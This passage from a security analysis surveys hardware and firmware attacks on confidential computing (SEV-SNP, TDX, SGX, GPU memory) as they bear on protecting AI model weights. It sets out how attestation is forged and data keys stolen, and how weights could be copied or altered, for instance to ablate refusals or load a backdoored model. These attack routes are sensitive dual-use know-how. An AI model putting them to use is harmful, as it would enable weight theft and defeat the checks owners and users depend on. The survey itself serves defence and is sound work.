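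*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that relies on outdated data, without changing the routing. When a processor core changes some data, the new version may exist only in the core's cache for a while. The fabric normally checks the caches whenever another component asks for that data, so that all of them see the same version. The hypervisor could switch this check off for the Secure Processor, which then read old data from main memory. When the Secure Processor wrote to main memory, an older value from a core's cache could also later overwrite what it had written. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the control page, again gaining debug access.

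Schlüter and Shinde describe Staleus as more dangerous than AMD does. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates it as medium, mentions only a loss of integrity and says a practical attack requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate and the ability to read memory as well as write it. They are more convincing on secrecy, since an attacker who can switch on debug mode can read everything. Both sides agree that the flaw affects fourth- and fifth-generation chips.

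The most recent attack, Mior, became public in November 2026 and again targets the routing of the ownership table. Like Fabricked, it needs control of both the UEFI and the hypervisor. *Mior* (2026) describes sending the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, instead of making the writes disappear. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe that the Secure Processor reads back the values it writes to check them. The card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed unprotected.

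The Hacker News reports that the researchers gained debug access in all 1,000 attempts and forged attestation reports in a separate test. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests but made no difference, because the attacker got the Secure Processor to decrypt the memory. The researchers tested one fifth-generation chip and think the third and fourth generations may also be affected. AMD lists new firmware for the Secure Processor dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, after the attack had become public.

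It is unclear whether Intel's TDX has comparable weaknesses. Staleus can't apply directly to TDX, which doesn't rely on a separate security processor in this way. But Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test Intel's checks on routing because Intel doesn't document them. They cite a Google review that found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious UEFI but complained about missing specifications and source code. AMD has published much of its firmware, which makes flaws easier to find, so the larger number of known attacks on SEV-SNP is only weak evidence that TDX is safer.

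### What the attacks mean for weights

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Affected processors | Vendor's response | Main danger to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software on the host | Intel chips with SGX | Microcode | Theft of keys, forged reports |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode and platform firmware | Theft of the data key |
| TDXRay (2026) | Hypervisor | Intel chips with TDX | Left to programmers | Exposure of prompts |
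| HyperTheft (2024) | Hypervisor that can read ciphertexts | AMD chips with SEV | Optional ciphertext hiding on newer chips | Theft of weights that do the same task |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC, generations 1–3 | Microcode for generation 3 | An approved loader that skips its checks |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor and code on the same core | AMD EPYC, generations 3–5 | Microcode | The same, and theft of keys |
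| Fabricked (2026) | UEFI and hypervisor | AMD EPYC, generations 3–5 | Platform firmware | Theft, alteration and forged reports |
| BreakFAST (2026) | Hypervisor | Shown on AMD EPYC, generations 4 and 5 | Platform firmware | The same |
| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC, generations 4 and 5 | Platform firmware | The same |
| Mior (2026) | UEFI, hypervisor and an attached device | Shown on AMD EPYC, generation 5 | Secure Processor firmware, platform firmware planned for December | The same |

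Leaks through shared parts mainly threaten secrecy. An attacker can use them to get a key, and with it a perfect copy of the weights, but they don't change the model that other people are using. HyperTheft doesn't change the victim's model either, and it yields only an approximate substitute.

CacheWarp and StackWarp primarily threaten integrity. Nobody has demonstrated them against a model loader, but a loader depends on the same kind of decisions as a login program. It compares the hash of the weights with an expected value, verifies signatures on add-ons and checks for the owner's renewal. An attacker who could corrupt the result of one of these checks might load a model with a backdoor or keep an expired one running, and the attestation would still correctly describe the approved loader.

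The attacks on the Secure Processor break all three guarantees. With debug access, the hypervisor can copy the data key or the weights from the virtual machine's memory. It can also change the weights there after users have checked the attestation, for instance to ablate the model's refusals. It can't directly access weights that have already moved to a GPU. But the virtual machine holds the keys for the encrypted connection to the GPU and sends it commands, so a hypervisor that can rewrite the virtual machine's memory can probably have the weights sent back or replaced.

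A dishonest provider can benefit from a forged report without stealing anything. It can run a cheaper model in a modified loader and show customers the genuine loader's measurement. Since the modified loader also supplies the hash of the weights, it can report the hash that customers expect.

### Patches and version checks

Defenders of TEEs can reply that vendors repair these flaws and that attestation shows whether a machine has the repair. The point about attestation is strong because an AMD chip's signing key depends on its patch level. Fabricked can replace a measurement but can't give the chip the signing key of a repaired version, so a key service that requires the repaired version stops the attack, even when the customer who owns the server doesn't want to install the update.

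Disclosure has often worked well too. AMD released the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same firmware packages in late 2025. The researchers kept BreakFAST secret until 12 May 2026 (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026, *BreakFAST*), so server makers had the fix for about five months before the details came out.

Version checks have gaps, however. AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July 2025 and described the flaw publicly on 15 January 2026, but didn't add the minimum versions for attestation until 27 February, so for six weeks the attack was public and owners had no official value to require. AMD's notice on Staleus lists no minimum version. The Staleus fix comes in the same packages as the one for Fabricked, so requiring the minimum version for Fabricked may also rule out machines vulnerable to Staleus, but AMD doesn't confirm this in the notice. Version checks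 also can't show that a program is free of the leaks that AMD and Intel leave programmers to prevent.

New flaws also keep appearing, and at least seven that affect SEV-SNP became public in 2026, including StackWarp, SKYFALL and the four attacks on the Secure Processor. AMD (2026) reported in February that a privileged attacker could write to the ownership table while SEV-SNP was starting up. A separate AMD notice, *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, describes a flaw that could make a protected machine use address translations left over from another one. Mior is particularly discouraging because it attacks the same table as Fabricked in a similar way, and the fix for Fabricked didn't prevent it.

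Intel has also issued repeated fixes. By February 2026, it had released 21 updates that raised the version required for attestation, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*. In August, Intel (2026) published a high-severity advisory about the TDX module, the software that separates protected machines from the hypervisor. One of the flaws it described could let an attacker gain extra privileges and read information, though only through a complex attack.

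How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. After an update and a restart, a provider can no longer use the old flaw to alter a running model or forge reports about it, so customers regain those guarantees. But an update can't restore the secrecy of weights that a customer copied during the months between the flaw's discovery and its repair, since the customer still has the copy.

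Checking versions only when the model starts makes this worse. A customer could load the weights on an up-to-date machine, leave it running, and wait for someone to publish the next flaw. BreakFAST, for example, works on protected machines that have already passed attestation. An owner can limit the danger by making the loader request frequent renewals. As soon as a new flaw becomes known, the owner can refuse them until the customer has updated and restarted the server. This doesn't help against a flaw that the customer discovers first.

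## Attacks on memory hardware and on attestation

Updates can repair most of the flaws that a malicious hypervisor exploits, but they can't change a server's wiring. The processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and that data travels over exposed connections on the motherboard. A customer who owns the machine or a technician with access to the rack can open the case and attach equipment to those connections.

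In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory bus of an SGX machine and worked out the enclave's memory access patterns from the addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites published estimates that such equipment costs around $170,000. Researchers have since built working attacks for between $10 and $1,000, so companies that rely on TEEs can no longer argue, as they often did, that only a well-equipped laboratory could mount a physical attack.

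### What encrypted memory gives away

The newer attacks exploit the two weaknesses of server memory encryption described earlier, its determinism and its lack of freshness.

Determinism matters most for secrets that a program handles in small pieces. Suppose a program works through a secret key two bits at a time and stores each piece, a number from 0 to 3, at the same address. Earlier, it stored the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 there in an order that the attacker knows. An interposer records the following (real ciphertexts are 16 bytes long):

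| What the program stores | What the interposer records |
|---|---|
| The known values 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9c, 41, e7, 2b |
| Three pieces of the secret key | e7, 9c, e7 |

The attacker can look up the second row in the first and read the pieces as 2, 0 and 2 without breaking any encryption.

Model weights are much harder to read this way, because a 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights and can take 2¹²⁸ different values, far too many for a dictionary. The attacker therefore targets the keys that protect the weights.

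Without freshness checks, an attacker can also make a loader accept old data. Suppose the loader stores the number of queries a customer has left, currently 1,000, and writes 999 after the next query. If the customer uses the interposer to block that write, the old ciphertext stays in memory and still decrypts correctly to 1,000. The customer has to know when to block the write but doesn't need to know what the ciphertext contains.

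### From BadRAM to WireTap

BadRAM, from 2024, was the first of the cheap attacks and didn't need an interposer. Every memory module contains a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. BadRAM makes this chip report more memory than the module has, so that two different addresses, called aliases, lead to the same physical location. The processor blocks the hypervisor from the protected address but not from its alias, so the hypervisor can save, replace and restore a protected machine's ciphertext. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke put the total cost at about $10 and needed access to the memory module only once. They used the aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation.

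AMD responded with a check for aliases, which Intel's server TEEs already had. Battering RAM, an attack from 2025, gets past the check with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts and creates aliases afterwards. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the device costs under 50 euros. According to Keysight (2025), the attack let the attacker read and write SGX enclave memory in plaintext and falsify the attestation of SEV-SNP virtual machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it works only on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5.

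WireTap, developed separately at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively observes memory traffic. Its interposer builds a dictionary of ciphertexts like the one above. Intel acknowledges that both WireTap and Battering RAM can expose SGX attestation keys. Keysight puts WireTap's cost at about $1,000. Intel also mentions a third attack, reported by the security company Fortanix, that would replay old data.

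TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that systems with DDR5 memory are also vulnerable. WireTap and Battering RAM had targeted Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4, so it could still be argued that newer hardware was safe because DDR5 runs faster and sends its commands in a different format.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | What the attacker does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
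| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | Altered module | Creates aliases from the start | Broken SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Creates aliases while the server runs | SGX memory read and changed, SEV-SNP attestation falsified |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Listens | SGX attestation keys exposed |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Listens | Forged SGX and TDX attestation, signing keys taken from an SEV-SNP machine |
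| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Blocks writes | TDX memory read and changed, TDX measurement forged |

### How TEE.fail forges attestation

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated laboratory equipment from second-hand marketplaces. It could monitor only one of many memory channels, but the attacker also controls the host's operating system, which decides where data goes. The researchers used this control to put the data they wanted on the monitored module and to stop the enclave at the right moments.

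The researchers targeted a small Intel-signed enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key, a machine-specific secret on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. The enclave processes secret numbers in small pieces when it signs with the key, and the researchers recovered the key from the ciphertexts of a single signing operation. They could then approve their own attestation keys and sign a report for any measurement, on any computer, with or without a TEE.

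The attacked machine had all of Intel's updates and the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation gives. The version checks that stop many software attacks therefore don't stop this attack. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

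AMD's newest processors are also vulnerable. Ciphertext hiding conceals encrypted memory only from the hypervisor, and the ciphertexts still travel over the wires between the processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues used these ciphertexts to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. OpenSSL's code already followed the vendors' advice to keep memory accesses independent of secrets, but that doesn't disguise repeated values in memory.

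### GPU work outside the TEE

The GPU's own attestation does not reveal a forged processor report, even though Nvidia's GPUs sign their reports with separate keys. Software inside the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's report and confirms that the GPU belongs to the same system. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can run any software in its place.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's checks while running with no TEE protection. The GPU that signed the attestation was real and correctly configured, but the applications weren't running on it.

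The consequences for weights are the same as when software flaws let an attacker forge reports, except that users would also see a valid GPU report.

### DDRop and blocked writes

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, can change what a protected machine has in memory, whereas TEE.fail can read secrets and forge reports but can't alter memory. DDR5's command format makes memory aliases impractical, so the researchers interfered with its error handling instead. Their interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and blocks the module's error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The device runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. Its parts cost $159 per system when someone builds ten, excluding labour and development.

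On Intel TDX, the attack targets the page tables, which determine what physical memory each protected machine can use:

1. The attacker leaves prepared ciphertext in a page of memory that the TDX module will later use for a page table.
2. The TDX module writes empty entries to the page to clear it, and the interposer blocks those writes.
3. The prepared ciphertext remains and decrypts into false entries, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address.

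In TDX's default mode, the attacker can then corrupt the settings of other protected machines. As with Fabricked, each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on a victim's debug mode. After copying the victim's memory, the attacker restores the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status never changes.

Intel's stronger mode, which adds a cryptographic checksum to memory, prevents attackers from tampering with other virtual machines in this way, but not with their own. The control data of their own virtual machine uses that machine's key, so their changes get valid checksums. They can start a malicious virtual machine, overwrite its launch measurement with that of a trusted one and request a report, which the TDX module signs. Key release depends on this measurement, so a customer could use DDRop to obtain a model's data key even with the stronger mode on.

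DDRop also works against SGX on servers and against SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). After one short visit to the machine, the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the visitor could be a rogue technician, someone who handles the server during delivery, or a law enforcement agency with a court order.

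### One compromised machine

Suppose a model owner's key service releases the data key to any machine with a valid, up-to-date report. Hundreds of thousands of machines may qualify, and nearly all of their operators may be honest, but a thief needs only one machine, and can choose it, buy it, and practise on it for as long as necessary. With TEE.fail, the thief can then extract an attestation key and use an ordinary computer to request the model.

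Compromising a TEE does more harm when it protects model weights than in most other uses, because every machine that runs the model receives the same weights. An attacker who compromises one server therefore gets the whole model, whereas compromising one of a messaging company's servers exposes only the messages that pass through it.

Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, kept its contracts private with a single master key shared among all its participants' enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key from one participant's enclave and used it to get the master key. They did not need the machine's attestation key, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this attack. A model whose data key goes to every customer has the same structure.

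The owner also cannot undo the loss. Intel can revoke a stolen attestation key, and the owner can encrypt the next version of the model with a new data key, but the thief keeps a readable copy of the old version.

A list of approved chips would limit the danger from a stolen Provisioning Certification Key, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. The thief can forge a report about any software but can't attribute it to another chip.

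### Connections that end at the wrong machine

An attacker may not need to forge an attestation report if they can use a genuine one for the wrong connection. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. "Attested TLS" adds an attestation report, usually during the handshake. Sardar's team at TU Dresden found two general ways to misdirect such connections.

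In a diversion attack, two machines run identical approved software, and an attacker on the network redirects the client from one to the other. Both machines produce valid reports, because a report describes the software but not where it is running. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard. Diversion is dangerous if the attacker has an interposer on the second machine.

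In a relay attack, the report comes from a machine that the client never really reaches. For key release, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker obtains the private key that an approved loader uses for its connections.
2. The key service sends a nonce to what it takes for the loader, but the attacker receives it.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine loader, which returns a genuine report containing the nonce and the hash of its public key.
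4. The attacker passes the report on and completes the handshake with the stolen private key.
5. The key service finds nothing wrong and sends the data key to the attacker.

The nonce and the hash are both correct, but neither shows that the loader took part in this particular connection.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the affected systems, which include Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, several Privasys products, and Meta's Private Processing. The main vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and some related flaws in individual products score 9.1 or more. The proposed standard's drafters withdrew it in July 2026, and Privasys moved to a different method in September. As of that month, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable.

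The severity of the relay attack depends on how the attacker gets the private key in step 1. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that only a physical attack could expose the key if the TEE and its software are sound, so the relay is one more consequence of interposers. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys also leak without physical access. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, and a key made from such numbers might be guessable. Sakurai's assumption that the TEE and software are sound is reasonable for judging the protocol alone, but the flaws in loaders and processors described earlier make it risky for a model's owner, who cannot undo the loss of the model.

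The researchers broke a way of combining attestation with TLS, which developers can replace without new hardware. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but it is right to argue in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the headlines about a broken "core trust mechanism" went too far.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then, the two ends of the connection share a secret unique to that connection, and the machine can include a value derived from that secret in its report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the key service and the loader, each with a different secret, so the loader's report doesn't match the key service's connection. Since most uses require repeated attestation anyway, they see little reason to keep the earlier step as well.

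*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another proposal, TLSLatch, which leaves existing software unchanged. It attests that the server's temporary key for each connection originated inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Neither repair helps if the attacker can forge the attestation report, because a forged report can contain whatever value the verifier expects.

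### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can also tamper with weights in place, without reading or decrypting them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows, and reading some rows rapidly can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, had long been known in ordinary computer memory. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an Nvidia GPU, the RTX A6000. The attacker needs permission to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, but doesn't need physical access.

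A single flip can ruin a network because of the way computers store fractions. A common two-byte format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f, and the value is

± (1 + f/1024) · 2^(e − 15).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. One weight 65,536 times too large can dominate its layer's output. In the Toronto tests, one flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

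This attack sabotages the model but gives the attacker little control over what the model does instead. The researchers found only eight bits that they could flip, while refusal ablation changes whole weight matrices. GPUBreach, a successor from 2026, is more worrying because it flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which lets an ordinary program read and write other programs' GPU memory. An attacker could then copy the weights or edit them at will.

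Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits as the GPU reads them, which stops the original attack. Nvidia recommends turning it on, although on the A6000 it slows some models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. Error correction can't reliably fix several flips in the same small group of bits. The Toronto researchers found no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, but that doesn't rule them out.

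Confidential mode helps mainly by assigning the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, so no one else's program runs beside the model. The H100 doesn't encrypt its GPU memory, so encryption doesn't help. If the loader checks the hash only once, it misses the bit flip, which happens after the weights have loaded. The loader could repeat the check at intervals, but this would slow the system somewhat.

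### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from the security guarantees of their server TEEs. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also excludes attacks that use memory aliases, and Intel told customers to check how well each platform they trust is physically protected.

Many customers, however, bought TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about physical security, and quotes a security veteran who was surprised that physical access is "somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that attestation verifies that a connection ends in a TEE on a genuine platform but gives no information about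 the building that houses it.

### Guarded sites and approved machines

The simplest defense is to run valuable models only in guarded buildings. Locked cages and cameras make it harder to install an interposer, but they cost money and don't remove the threat from the insiders, suppliers and courts that De Meulemeester and colleagues mention. The model's owner also needs to know that the machine requesting the key is in the guarded building.

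Several schemes provide this information by listing the chips an organisation controls. In TEE Anchor, the organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A report forged with a key from another chip fails this check. The organisation can also revoke a machine it sells or suspects, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

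Sakurai measured an added delay of about 5 milliseconds per check. His comparison with other schemes naturally favours his own, but it shows how they differ:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | Apparently unavailable to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
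| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator | Confidential virtual machines with a TPM, a separate security component | 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report, and the TPM's own flaws |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a shared register | Machines that members have verified | Costly checks such as inspections in person, and a majority vote for each addition |
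| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Only as good as the organisation's own security |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) introduced Data Center Execution Assurance, which *Mind the Gap* describes as combining the chip manufacturer's root of trust with the data-centre operator's. Chuang and colleagues report that since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have started to verify locations or approve individual processors.

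Reviewers of Sardar and colleagues' work asked how a verifier would obtain the list of legitimate chip identifiers. Even with the list, a verifier can't detect an insider who attaches an interposer to an approved machine, because the attestation report still comes from an approved chip. Meta told the article's author that its protections would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its WhatsApp servers, but did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets.

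The owner can register a customer's servers, which prevents other people from posing as that customer. The main limitation is that registration doesn't physically secure the customer's building. If the customer attacks its own registered machine, the owner has at best a record of which machines received the key.

### Enclosures and better memory

When an attacker has physical possession of a machine, protection has to come from the hardware itself. Banks already use security modules that erase their keys when someone opens or drills into the case. The same design could protect a server that runs a protected model, since the weights on its disks are useless without the data key. The enclosure would have to surround the memory modules as well as the processor and still let out the heat from several GPUs. Technicians could no longer replace a faulty memory module without erasing the keys, and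 a false alarm would take the model offline until the owner released the data key again.

Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD's Versal Gen 2 chips are getting tamper-resistant hardware, including protection for the back of the silicon. Versal chips are programmable devices, not the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP. Protecting the silicon would also leave the wires to separate memory modules exposed.

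Better memory encryption would address the cause. Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against alias attacks such as Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. However, the mode lacks freshness, and DDRop shows that attackers could still forge the measurement of their own machine. Encryption that changes with every write, combined with an integrity tree, as in the first SGX processors, would stop both the dictionaries and the replays. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned such strong cryptography for large memories, and Chuang and colleagues call for research into versions that scale. Any solution would need new processors, so it would not protect servers already in use.

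The remaining option is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, where an interposer can't reach the connection. De Meulemeester and Wilke consider this solution principled but inflexible, because it limits the amount of memory and customers can't add more. Large GPUs already have such memory, but the decrypted weights still pass through the server's exposed memory modules on the way to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested an accelerator that communicates directly with the key service, which would avoid that step.
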